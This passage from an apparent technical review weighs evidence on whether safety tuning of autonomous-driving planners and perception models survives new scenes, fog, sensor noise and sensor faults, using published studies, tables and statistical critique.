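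BLUE's success rate is 4.7 points higher than SimLingo's on ordinary routes and 4.0 points higher on altered ones, so the retained gain is 0.85. The relative benefit shrinks much more, from 23% fewer failures than SimLingo on ordinary routes to 9% fewer on altered ones. Both gains are uncertain. With 100 routes and three runs of each, the standard error of the difference in success rate would be about 3 points on ordinary routes and 4 on altered ones, even if every run were independent.

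### Tuning planners on generated crashes

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (October 2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues tuned two camera-based driving systems, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 50 generated crash scenes each. They trained only the planning part and left perception unchanged, but the study has the best evidence so far on whether a safety gain carries over to scenes from a different source.

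Finding dangerous scenes for a planner that works from images takes a lot of computation. A search has to try many movements of the other vehicle, and rendering realistic video for a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. Seyam and colleagues avoided rendering images during the search by using a surrogate, a stand-in for the driving system that needs less computation. It keeps an exact copy of the planning part but replaces the cameras and perception with a small network that receives the true positions of vehicles and lanes. The search can then calculate directly how changing the other vehicle's steering or acceleration would affect the danger.

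The search starts from a recorded scene and steers one vehicle towards the surrogate's planned path. It keeps this attacker on the road and within realistic limits, and the surrogate replans as the attacker moves. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the search looks for attacks with different timings and angles of approach.

For each attack, the planner also needs a correct response to learn. A second search holds the attacker's movement fixed and finds the escape path that stays on the road and leaves the most room. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction time, the program discards the scene as unavoidable, as it did for 15% of attacks. It renders video only for the 50 scenes chosen for each planner. The planners then train on these scenes mixed with ordinary nuScenes recordings.

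### Results in a different simulator

Seyam and colleagues tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs recorded nuScenes scenes and places another vehicle on a collision course. That vehicle may be stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or coming from the side. They also used Challenger, an open-loop benchmark in which another vehicle passes close to the recorded path without touching the car. For comparison, they tuned each planner on three other sets of 50 generated scenes, using the same training procedure.

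| Tuning data | SparseDrive: NeuroNCAP collisions | SparseDrive: Challenger collisions | DiffusionDrive: NeuroNCAP collisions | DiffusionDrive: Challenger collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 1.00% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery from driving errors | 23.8% | 0.94% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 17.9% | 0.91% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Challenger-style scenes | 19.1% | 0.87% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
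| Attacks on the planner itself | 12.2% | 0.86% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

Tuning on attacks against the planner cut the closed-loop collision rate by 15.8 points for SparseDrive and 18.3 for DiffusionDrive. Extra training alone doesn't explain these reductions. The recovery scenes, in which the vehicle corrects its own errors with no attacker present, account for a reduction of only 4.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. The results for tuned planners are averages over three training runs, which varied much more for DiffusionDrive. Treating the untuned rates as exact gives a 95% range for the reduction of about 14 to 18 points for SparseDrive and 7 to 30 for DiffusionDrive.

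The planners had not trained on the test scenes, which NeuroNCAP reconstructs from recordings. Their training videos came from MagicDriveV2, a generative video model, so the planners can't have gained merely by adapting to the look of generated video. Still, both sets of scenes derive from nuScenes, with the same cities and cameras, and in both the danger is a single vehicle on a collision course. The training scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so the halved collision rate is not evidence of how the planners would respond to a child running into the road.

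Seyam and colleagues don't report how often the tuned planners still crash in scenes like those they trained on, so we can't calculate how much of the safety gain carries over to new scenes. The untuned SparseDrive's 28.0% collision rate is only about half the NeuroNCAP rate in *CriticalScenes*, so the two papers presumably ran or scored the test differently.

The gain varied by crash type. On NeuroNCAP's five-point scale, side-collision scores rose by about 1.5 points for both planners. Head-on scores rose by only 0.3 points for SparseDrive and 0.6 for DiffusionDrive, and head-on encounters were the weakest category after tuning. SparseDrive did better in head-on encounters when tuned on the scripted or Challenger-style scenes instead.

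### When the open-loop test picks the wrong planner

For DiffusionDrive, the best tuning depends on the benchmark. Tuning on Challenger-style scenes produced the lowest collision rate on Challenger but the highest on NeuroNCAP, where the planner did no better than before tuning. Selecting a version from the Challenger results alone would therefore mean choosing one that crashes twice as often in closed loop as the best version.

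The Challenger test resembles the Challenger-style training scenes because the same process generated both. After tuning, DiffusionDrive's collisions fell by 62% on Challenger but did not fall on NeuroNCAP, which does not resemble the training scenes. The same tuning cut SparseDrive's collisions by 13% on Challenger and 32% on NeuroNCAP. The gain on Challenger therefore did not reliably predict the gain on NeuroNCAP, which was smaller for DiffusionDrive and larger for SparseDrive.

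Challenger's definition of a correct response probably contributes. Its recorded driver passes close to the other vehicle without reacting, because that vehicle was added after the recording. A planner trained on these labels therefore learns to hold its course, which leads to a crash in NeuroNCAP.

### Scenes generated against another planner

Seyam and colleagues also tuned each planner on the scenes generated against the other one.

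| Planner | Tuned on its own scenes | Tuned on the other planner's scenes | Share of the reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 12.2% collisions | 15.7% collisions | 78% |
| DiffusionDrive | 19.2% collisions | 30.8% collisions | 37% |

DiffusionDrive's safety gain fell from 18.3 points to 6.7 when it trained on attack scenes designed for SparseDrive rather than for DiffusionDrive itself. Its collision rate was 30.8%, the same as when Seyam and colleagues trained it on ordinary scripted dangerous scenes, with escapes from their own search as labels.

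One reason may be that the planners have different weaknesses. The attacks found against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches, while those against SparseDrive were more varied. SparseDrive still kept a large share, 78%, and with only two planners it is hard to tell how general the effect is.

Only the source of the training scenes changed here, while the test stayed the same, so this is a different question from whether a gain lasts in new conditions. It matters for perception tuning, which also tends to use one particular planner or controller, because a tuned detector may lose some of its advantage if a manufacturer later replaces the planner.

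### If the car saw the danger, can better perception help?

Seyam and colleagues tuned only the planners because of an analysis of the original systems' crashes. Perception had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's NeuroNCAP collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, so the researchers concluded that planning was the bottleneck.

If this is right, tuning perception to miss fewer vehicles would achieve little in these scenes. With every run weighted equally, DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0% of runs. It crashed without having detected the other vehicle in only 1.2% of runs, so eliminating all of those crashes would still leave a collision rate of 27.8%. The planner tuning also supports this conclusion, because it halved collisions without changing perception. The information needed to avoid many of the crashes must therefore already have been available.

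The definition of "detected" is generous, however. The other vehicle counts as detected if recall is at least 0.5 while it is between 5 and 35 metres away. If recall here means the share of frames in which the system finds the vehicle, the system could miss it in half of them and still meet the threshold. For example, two cars approaching each other at a combined 20 m/s close the gap from 35 metres to 5 in 1.5 seconds. A system that misses the other car until it is 20 metres away, and then sees it in every frame, meets the threshold but loses half of that time to react.

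With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of collisions that involved a detected vehicle falls only moderately, to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and 92.5% for SparseDrive. Average recall in DiffusionDrive's runs was 0.87 and was higher at close range than at long range. Late or patchy detection could explain some of the crashes, but probably not most.

The object list can also give the wrong position for a detected vehicle. The analysis doesn't include a threshold for how close a reported position must be to the true one, and recall doesn't measure errors in speed or heading. Speed and heading errors matter most when a vehicle comes from the side, because the planner must predict where it will be in a second or two. Side scenes had the best recall of the three types, 0.915, but DiffusionDrive still crashed in half of them. The crashes could come from bad planning, or from a poor estimate of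 the other car's motion despite good detection. The EC-IoU experiment on SparseDrive also lowered planned collisions without improving general detection, which suggests that box location can matter independently of recall.

Another result from the same study suggests that location errors weren't the main problem, at least in ordinary driving. The surrogates receive true positions, yet on recorded nuScenes drives they planned collisions almost as often as the real systems did. The SparseDrive surrogate planned collisions in 1.52% of samples, compared with 1.60% for SparseDrive itself, and the DiffusionDrive surrogate did so in 1.07%, compared with 1.33% for DiffusionDrive. This evidence is weakened by the surrogates' training, because the small network in each one was trained to imitate the real system's output and may have learned some of its mistakes.

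The main limit on the 95.9% figure is its test conditions. The test added no fog, noise or camera faults, and the threats were ordinary vehicles, which detectors learn from thousands of examples. Fog more than halved the accuracy of Fan and colleagues' base detector on relevant objects, and in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ failed to detect unfamiliar obstacles in clear view. Perception errors would probably cause a larger share of crashes in fog or with unfamiliar obstacles. The objection is strong for familiar vehicles in clear images, so anyone tuning a detector for such scenes should first check how many crashes its errors cause.

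### From Singapore to Boston

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests base and adapted driving systems in both familiar and new scenes. The researchers left three systems (UniAD, VAD and LTF) unchanged and added an adapter, which suggests 20 corrected versions of the planned path, and a value model, which picks the one with the best expected result for route following, lane position, collision avoidance and speed.

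Both parts learned from simulated drives in which the car strayed from its recorded path. The simulator, HUGSIM, reconstructs nuScenes scenes in 3D so that it can show them from new viewpoints. The training drives used scenes from Singapore. Lin and colleagues tested the systems on 70 of those scenes, 70 Boston scenes not used in training, and 10 safety-critical scenes with added vehicles that drive aggressively. HUGSIM's overall score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort.

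| System | Singapore: base → adapted | Boston: base → adapted | Retained gain | Safety-critical: base → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 60.9 | 0.82 | 4.5 → 70.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 29.3 → 61.2 | 0.91 | 16.0 → 74.7 |
| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 41.9 → 57.0 | 1.14 | 24.2 → 56.3 |

Most of the gain remained when testing moved from Singapore to Boston, a substantial change because traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. The change was smaller for the full systems than for the added parts, because UniAD and VAD had originally been trained on nuScenes, which covers both cities. The same simulator also produced the training and test images, so the result shows that the adaptation carried over to other streets, but not that it would work with images from another source.

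The overall score is mostly about finishing the route. UniAD's average route completion in Boston rose from 39.3% to 93.7%. The non-collision score gives a less impressive picture:

| System | Change in non-collision score: Singapore | Boston | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | +19.5 | +12.9 | +0.6 |
| VAD | +7.0 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| LTF | −0.5 | +3.5 | −8.9 |

By this measure, UniAD kept 66% of its gain in Boston but almost none in the safety-critical scenes, where LTF became worse.

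The non-collision score is hard to interpret, though. Lin and colleagues explain that HUGSIM's inaccurate vehicle outlines cause false collisions, most of which don't end the run. The score also depends on how long a run lasts. In the safety-critical scenes, the original UniAD completed only 11.4% of its route, compared with 95.1% after adaptation, so the adapted version had far more chances to hit something. A serious collision ends the run, so a system that nearly always finishes can't have many of them. The main results don't include the share of runs that ended in a collision, which would resolve the uncertainty.

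It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from a safety signal. In Boston, removing the collision part of the value model barely changed UniAD's score, from 60.9 to 60.8 (both without the adapter). Removing the lane-position part lowered it to 43.2, and removing the route-following part lowered it to 5.1. The improvement on ordinary streets therefore came mainly from keeping the car on its route. The collision part mattered more in the safety-critical scenes, where removing it led to earlier crashes and clearly lower route completion. But there were only 10 of those scenes, so a single one can change an average by up to 10 points.

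### Test crashes from the same generator

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (March 2025) report that their training method, SafeFusion, improved planning by 56% in collision-prone scenarios, which were similar to those used in training. The planner they tested receives true object positions, so the result doesn't involve perception.

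A program called CollisionGen generates the crash scenarios. A language model turns written descriptions of crashes into a structured list of vehicles, speeds and actions, and a second model uses the list to place moving vehicles on a real map. The program then keeps only scenarios in which vehicles follow their lanes, the planner's car is in a collision and at least one available path would have avoided it. Of 53,510 generated scenarios, 1,902 passed these checks.

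Recorded crashes don't show what the driver should have done, so the planner can't learn from them by imitation. SafeFusion instead gives the planner a fixed set of possible paths. A simulator scores every path in each scenario for safety, progress and comfort, and the planner learns to predict those scores and choose a good path.

Wang and colleagues split the 1,902 scenarios at random, using 1,702 for training and 200 for testing. The test and training crashes therefore have the same kinds of description and the same generator and filters. Their maps also come from one collection, so some may show the same streets. This is the kind of leakage described in the previous section, so the 56% gain was measured in reference conditions.

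The 56% figure is the relative rise in an overall planning score, from 0.266 to 0.415 (out of 1), not a reduction in crashes. Part of that rise did not come from crash data. The planner that scored 0.266 had learned partly by imitating human drivers. The same planner trained without imitation or crash scenarios scored 0.336, and SafeFusion improves on that by 24%. Even this comparison favors SafeFusion, because it also had an extra round of training.

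Wang and colleagues ran one test outside their generated crashes, using recorded drives from the OpenScene dataset. On ordinary drives, SafeFusion scored 0.832 and the version without imitation or crash data scored 0.833, so the crash training neither helped nor hurt. On the OpenScene scenes where the earlier planner had crashed or come dangerously close to crashing, the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400.

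That second figure may overstate how much of the gain carries over from generated crashes to real near misses, because choosing scenes by the base model's failures favours the tuned model, as the previous section explained. The collision-avoidance score on the whole OpenScene test set was 0.982 before the crash training and 0.980 after it. Either the hard scenes were too few to affect the average, or the planner lost about as much in other scenes as it gained in the hard ones.

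## Do safety gains survive bad weather, sensor noise and sensor faults?

The planner tests in the previous section mostly used clear images and working sensors. Safety tuning could matter more when fog or a dirty lens degrades the sensor data, but few studies test this. Most measure how much worse a single driving system performs on degraded data, and some test whether training on degraded images helps.

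Apart from the fog test by Fan and colleagues, the closest evidence comes from Keswani and Bhattacharyya (*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, 2025). They added noise to the lidar readings of safety-trained driving policies, which choose steering and acceleration directly from sensor readings. One kind of safety training gave a larger advantage with the noise than without it, but they did not test a separate perception model.

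### How tests imitate a faulty sensor

Most tests start with good sensor data and alter it before it reaches the driving system.

| Fault | What the test does to the data | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Adds a random number to each pixel | Faint and distant objects disappear in the grain |
| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours, along a line for motion blur | Edges smear and small objects merge with the background |
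| Lidar point loss | Deletes points at random, in whole scan lines or in one region | Fewer points remain on each object |
| Camera failure | Replaces all or part of an image with black, or repeats an old frame | Part of the surroundings is missing or out of date |
| Miscalibration | Rotates or shifts one sensor's data | Objects appear in the wrong place |

Miscalibration can be dangerous even if the model detects every object. A sensor that points one degree to the side misplaces a pedestrian 30 metres ahead by about half a metre, which may be enough to put them outside the vehicle's lane on the object list.

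### The fog equation

Fog weakens the light that arrives from an object and adds light scattered by the droplets. The usual model combines the two:

pixel brightness = scene brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t)

t = e^(−β × distance)

Here t is the share of the scene's light that gets through, and β is the scattering coefficient, which is higher in thicker fog. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. That distance is about 3 / β, so a coefficient of 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 metres.

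Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 40 on a scale of 0 to 255) stands in front of a lighter road surface (100), in fog with a brightness of 200.

| Distance | Scene light that arrives | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 m | 74% | 81 | 126 | 44 |
| 30 m | 41% | 135 | 159 | 24 |
| 50 m | 22% | 164 | 178 | 13 |
| 100 m | 5% | 192 | 195 | 3 |

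At 50 metres in the fog, the coat and the road look pale grey, and their pixel values differ by only 13. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 10 would hardly matter in clear air, but here it is nearly as large as that difference. Fog and noise together can therefore make a detector miss a pedestrian it would find with either one alone.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, and about 22% survives each 50-metre crossing, so the echo from an object 50 metres away has about 5% of its clear-air strength. Droplets near the sensor also reflect light and create false points. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) approximates both effects by deleting points at random and adding false ones close to the car. Each point survives with probability e^(−α × distance), where α sets the severity.

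### Do severity levels match real conditions?

Test results are easier to apply to real roads when the severity of the test condition is given in a physical unit. Fog can be measured this way, but many tests, including those in CARLA, use their own scales. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) uses a coefficient of 0.3 for haze with a visibility of about 500 metres and 0.7 for dense fog with a visibility of about 100 metres. If these coefficients were per metre, visibility would be 10 and 4 metres, so they must be on another scale, which makes the stated visibilities hard to check.

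In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco set the severity of each perturbation (a deliberate change to the input) by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. People can therefore still understand the images, but level 3 noise and level 3 fog may not be equally severe for a detector or equally common on the road.

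Corruption datasets are collections of altered recordings that let different researchers test models on identical data. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 camera faults at five severities to ten clips of driving in Michigan, each about four seconds long, to make 600 altered clips. Severity ranges from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale without a physical unit, although the dataset lists the settings used for each clip. Each altered clip has only one added fault, so the dataset doesn't cover combinations such as rain with water drops on the lens.

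Aher's DRIVE-C dataset includes a matching clean version of every clip, so a researcher could run a base detector and a tuned one on both versions and compare how many detections each loses. But the objects in the clips are not labelled, so the researcher would have to add labels to check whether the detections were correct. DRIVE-C also includes no driving test and has so far provided no measurements of a safety gain or a loss of driving performance.

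Simulations of the same weather can also differ greatly. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco simulated lidar fog in three ways on the same recording. Their detector kept an average of 95% of its detections in one version, 88% in another and 77% in their own approximation, which was the only version that ran fast enough to use on a moving car.

The severity of the conditions can also change the conclusion about a safety gain. Fan and colleagues tuned a detector whose lead grew in moderate fog but shrank in the thickest fog, so a test at only one density could have shown either result.

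### Noise that changes with every frame

Many tests add new random noise to each frame, but mud on a lens stays in place and fog lasts for minutes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their perturbations are independent between frames and don't persist the way real degradation does.

Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the detector will practically never miss the pedestrian for two full seconds. But a tracker that needs four detections in a row, as in the system of Schreier and colleagues, will pass the pedestrian to the planner after about seven frames on average, instead of the four it would take with no misses. At 10 metres per second, the car travels about 3 metres during the extra frames.

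If mud causes the misses, the detector may lose the pedestrian for two seconds, during which the car travels 20 metres, and still find the pedestrian in all other frames. Independent noise with the same average miss rate causes many short delays but almost none of the long gaps that are most likely to lead to a crash.

A test with independent noise could make a safety-tuned model look better or worse than it should. It will exaggerate the benefit if the tuning mainly prevents isolated misses, but will not show most of the benefit if the tuning mainly helps the model recognise pedestrians who are partly hidden for a long time.

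### Altering the sensor data or the object list

Experimenters can also imitate bad perception by putting errors directly into the object list, such as deleting a pedestrian, shifting a car by a metre or adding an object that isn't there. Warner and colleagues distorted the position of a vehicle cutting in front of a truck in this way. The method is quick because it needs no images, and it can show which errors a planner tolerates.

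Injecting errors into object lists can't compare two perception models unless the errors reflect how each model behaves. If an experimenter deletes 20% of pedestrians from both lists, the measured safety gain will be zero whatever the tuning achieved. The experimenter could instead use a separate error model for each detector, like the substitutes Sadeghi and colleagues trained. They would have to fit both models to data from fog and make them reproduce long runs of misses, not just the average miss rate.

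Altering the sensor data tests the perception model itself, but the result depends on how realistic the alteration is. The experimenter also has to degrade every sensor consistently, which Fan and colleagues probably didn't do in their fog test. The test produces only the errors that the chosen weather causes, so it may miss a planner's weakness to rarer errors.

### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

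In July 2026, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco reported tests on a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras and three lidar sensors. They altered the live sensor data on board, so the road tests were closed-loop. The car drove at 20 km/h on a public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane.

One of the two systems tested uses a neural network to steer directly from camera images. The other has separate modules for perception, planning and control. Its perception module uses geometric rules to group lidar points that are close together and draws a box around each group, so the system has no trained detector that a safety signal could tune.

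The study covers 41 camera perturbations and 31 lidar perturbations. The researchers applied them to a 128-second recording, measured how fast they ran on the car's computers, and then drove with those that were fast enough. It includes 298 tests on recorded data, 298 on the car's hardware and 119 on the road, plus 30 drives for a separate training experiment. Several weather simulations were too slow to drive with. The camera fog took about 288 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 33, and one lidar snow model took 36 seconds per scan.

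For the camera system, error on recorded images predicted driving failures poorly. Its correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56, and none of the five worst cases by recorded error were among the five worst by failure rate. Simulated raindrops on the lens changed the steering output more than twice as much as JPEG compression did, but the car completed its route with the heaviest raindrops, while it steered too far and failed at the three highest compression levels.

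The lidar results show that a small loss of detections can be dangerous and a large one harmless:

| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on other road users only | 97% | Collision at all three severities |
| Impulse noise across the whole scan | 96% | Failure at all three severities |
| Point thinning, first method | 97% | Collision at two of three severities |
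| Point thinning, second method | 74% | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Narrower field of view | 38% | Collision at two of three severities |
| Misaligned sensor | 84% | Failure at all three severities |

When noise affected only other road users, the remaining boxes were off by no more than 6 centimetres on average, even at the worst severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles briefly vanish from the object list and reappear during the drives. They suggest that even short gaps can cause a collision, and that repeated gaps prevent the planner from settling on a path. The planner can therefore keep changing course even while the detector's average recall stays high.

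The delay from adding the noise may also have caused failures. Adding noise to individual road users took about 115 milliseconds per scan, during which the car moves 0.6 metres. But impulse noise took about 1 millisecond to add and also caused failures at every severity, so delay can't explain all of them. Some may be due to chance, since the study lists only one outcome for each severity.

These drives measured only loss of performance, because they didn't include safety-tuned versions of the systems for comparison. They are still relevant to how we test a safety-tuned model. If a tuned detector keeps 97% of its detections in fog and its base model keeps 94%, we can't tell from those figures alone which car is less likely to crash.

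### Does training on degraded images help on a real road?

The 30 additional drives compared two versions of the camera system. The researchers added a perturbed copy of each of about 292,000 training images, choosing the perturbation and its severity at random, then fine-tuned the network on the originals and the copies. Training used the ordinary steering error, with no extra weight for dangerous mistakes. Each version then drove the street three times in each of five real conditions.

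| Condition | Original: routes completed | Fine-tuned: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network failed in 11 of 12 drives in bad conditions, and the fine-tuned network failed in none. The difference is far too large to attribute to chance, but with only 12 drives, the fine-tuned network's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The retained gain is undefined because both networks completed every normal drive, so there was no gain in normal conditions to retain.

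The result shows that training on artificial images can help with real glare, mud and rain. It is weaker evidence that such training helps with unfamiliar kinds of degradation, because the researchers did not exclude any kind from training. The artificial images included raindrops, sun glare and dark splatter that resembles mud. The wet road was the closest to a new condition, and the original network completed one of its three drives on it. Both versions of the network had also trained on the test street, though in a different season.

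It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from extra training alone, because the original network didn't receive the same amount of further training on clean images. The fine-tuned network followed the route slightly more closely in normal conditions, with an average deviation of 1.02 metres compared with 1.18, so some of the improvement may be general.

### Retraining for simulated weather

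In the earlier comparison, published in 2025, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco tested on new roads and in at least one kind of weather absent from the training images. They collected 38 types of perturbation from the literature and tested 32 of them on two systems. One is SegFormer, a perception model that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. The other, tested in two simple simulators, is a network that steers and controls speed directly from images.

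Before any retraining, the same perturbation affected SegFormer and the driving network very differently. Gaussian noise, which adds random values to each pixel, lowered SegFormer's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.43, but the driving network still completed 86% of its routes in one simulator. Artificial snow lowered SegFormer's accuracy only to 0.64 but cut the driving network's success rate to 30%. The effect also depended on the simulator, as swapping colours reduced the success rate to 24% in one and 82% in the other. This part of the study measured only the loss of performance.

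They then fine-tuned SegFormer on perturbed images from a driving sequence it had not seen and tested it on another sequence. The images included artificial fog but no rain.

| Weather | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.055 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 0.155 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 0.265 |

The gain was largest in rain, so the benefit extended beyond the kinds of weather in the fine-tuning images. Some of the gain probably came from the additional driving sequence, because accuracy also rose in clear weather. SegFormer didn't drive a vehicle in this test, so the accuracy gains don't show whether driving would be safer.

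The researchers did report failure counts for the driving network. They let it drive on two new roads with perturbed images while a rule-based controller recorded the correct actions, then fine-tuned it on those recordings. They tested the original and fine-tuned versions on separate roads in simulated weather.

| Conditions | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 3 | 40% |
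| Dawn | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Rain | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| Snow | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| Fog | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Dark, overcast | 7 | 2 | 71% |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 | 73% |
| Starlight | 11 | 3 | 73% |

After fine-tuning, the network succeeded on two more roads in normal conditions and six more in fog, for a retained gain of 3 (six divided by two). Only at dawn was the gain smaller than in normal conditions. With so few roads, one more failure in normal conditions after fine-tuning would have doubled the retained gain in fog to 6. The paper describes 15 test roads, but nearly all its success rates match 14. The exception is the original network's reported 5% success rate in dark, overcast conditions. Seven failures on 14 roads would make that rate 50%, so the improvement there was probably 36 percentage points, not 80.

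This comparison covers both familiar and degraded conditions, but the training again had no safety signal. The original network also got no extra training on clean images of the two new roads. The fine-tuned version steered less smoothly in most conditions, including normal weather. A safety-tuned perception model would need to beat a base model that had also trained on degraded images, since such training takes few resources and evidently helps.

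### Planned paths from degraded recordings

Two other studies test vision-language models on many more scenes, but only in open loop. These models take in images and text, and can describe a scene as well as plan a path through it.

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind EC-IoU, altered nuScenes recordings in six ways, each at three severities. They compared the paths planned by several systems, including UniAD and VAD, which do not use language. Fog, snow, rain, brightness and motion blur affected both camera images and lidar points, while darkness affected only camera images.

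| System | Clean | Dark | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.69% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.89% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.44% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

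The figures are planned-collision rates. UniAD had the lowest rate on clean data, less than half that of DriveVLM, but DriveVLM had a lower rate than UniAD in every altered condition except darkness. UniAD's rate was 0.16 points lower than DriveVLM's on clean data and 0.12 points higher in fog. The two are separate systems, not one model before and after tuning, so this isn't evidence about tuning, but it shows that a lead on clean data can reverse.

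Liao and colleagues also divide each system's collision rate under corruption by its clean rate. OpenEMMA had the highest clean rate, but it looks robust by this measure because its rate barely changes. In fog, its planned paths still collided more often than UniAD's, even though UniAD's collision rate had more than quadrupled. Adding lidar and radar to RoboDriveVLM helped in all these conditions, but the version with all sensors did worst in darkness, even though its lidar data was intact.

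None of these systems was safety-tuned, so the comparison measures only how much their performance drops. The group also tested a version that adapts itself using unlabelled test data. The next section discusses this kind of adaptation.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that writes a short explanation of each plan. They altered the camera images in 1,996 driving scenes with four levels of noise, two of lighting and two of fog. The average distance between the planned path and the recorded one rose from 2.00 metres to 2.09 in heavy fog and 2.30 under the strongest noise.

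These averages hide large changes in individual plans. In heavy fog, 47% of plans differed from the clean-image plan by more than 5 metres, and under the strongest noise 71% did. Even the weakest noise changed 19% of plans by this much, without noticeably reducing average accuracy. The authors say a difference this large is enough to leave the lane at motorway speeds. But their formula appears to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres may mean only about 0.6 metres per point.

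When the model's explanation changed, its plan changed 5.3 times as much on average as when the explanation stayed the same. In one example, the explanation changed from one that mentioned the car ahead to one in which nothing needed attention. A vehicle can't use such a change directly as a warning, because detecting it requires a clean image of the same moment for comparison.

The main results measure a loss of accuracy, but one experiment compares the model with and without its explanations. Having the model write explanations reduced its path error by 0.30 metres on clean images, 0.25 in heavy fog and 0.30 under the strongest noise. The retained gain is therefore 0.83 (0.25/0.30) in heavy fog and 1 under the strongest noise. The experiment did not test safety tuning or measure crash rates, but the same design would suit a safety-tuned model.

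### Safety-trained policies with noisy lidar

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested policies trained by reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation. Each policy receives 120 lidar-like distance readings, plus the road edges, its own motion and the route ahead. It earns a reward for progress and incurs a cost of 2 for each time step when it touches another road user or leaves the road. Five training algorithms are designed to keep this cost low, so even the base policies have some safety training.

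The other version of each policy also has a model that predicts how soon the next violation will happen. After each practice drive, the program labels every moment with the number of steps until a collision or road departure, up to 60. The model learns to predict how likely each number is, and the policy receives these probabilities as additional input. Both versions train for 3.84 million steps, so the comparison is fairer than in the image-training studies.

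The benefit depended heavily on the algorithm and the data. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained policies on scenes from two recorded-traffic datasets, Waymo and nuPlan, and tested each policy on both. The table shows how much the prediction model reduced the average cost per drive. Negative numbers mean the cost increased.

| Algorithm | Trained on Waymo: gain on Waymo | Trained on Waymo: gain on nuPlan | Trained on nuPlan: gain on nuPlan | Trained on nuPlan: gain on Waymo |
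|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.93 | −0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.49 | 1.24 | 0.42 | 2.04 |
| TRPO-PID | −0.07 | 6.45 | −2.68 | −2.48 |
| OnCRPO | 1.01 | −2.06 | −1.96 | 3.80 |
| P3O | 0.71 | 1.44 | 0.49 | −0.46 |

In seven of the ten cases, the model lowered the cost on familiar data. When the policies were tested on the other collection, four of those gains at least doubled and three became losses. A gain on familiar data was therefore a poor predictor of the results on the other collection. The published figures show the variation between drives but not between training runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance in training.

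To test sensor noise, the researchers added random noise to the lidar readings of the Waymo-trained policies and ran 500 familiar scenes at each noise level. The paper's text gives figures for one algorithm, CPO. Without noise, its average cost was 2.00 for the base policy and 1.52 with the prediction model. Fairly low noise raised the base policy's cost to more than 10, while the cost with the prediction model stayed below 3 at every level tested. The safety gain grew from about 0.5 to more than 7, a retained gain of at least 14.

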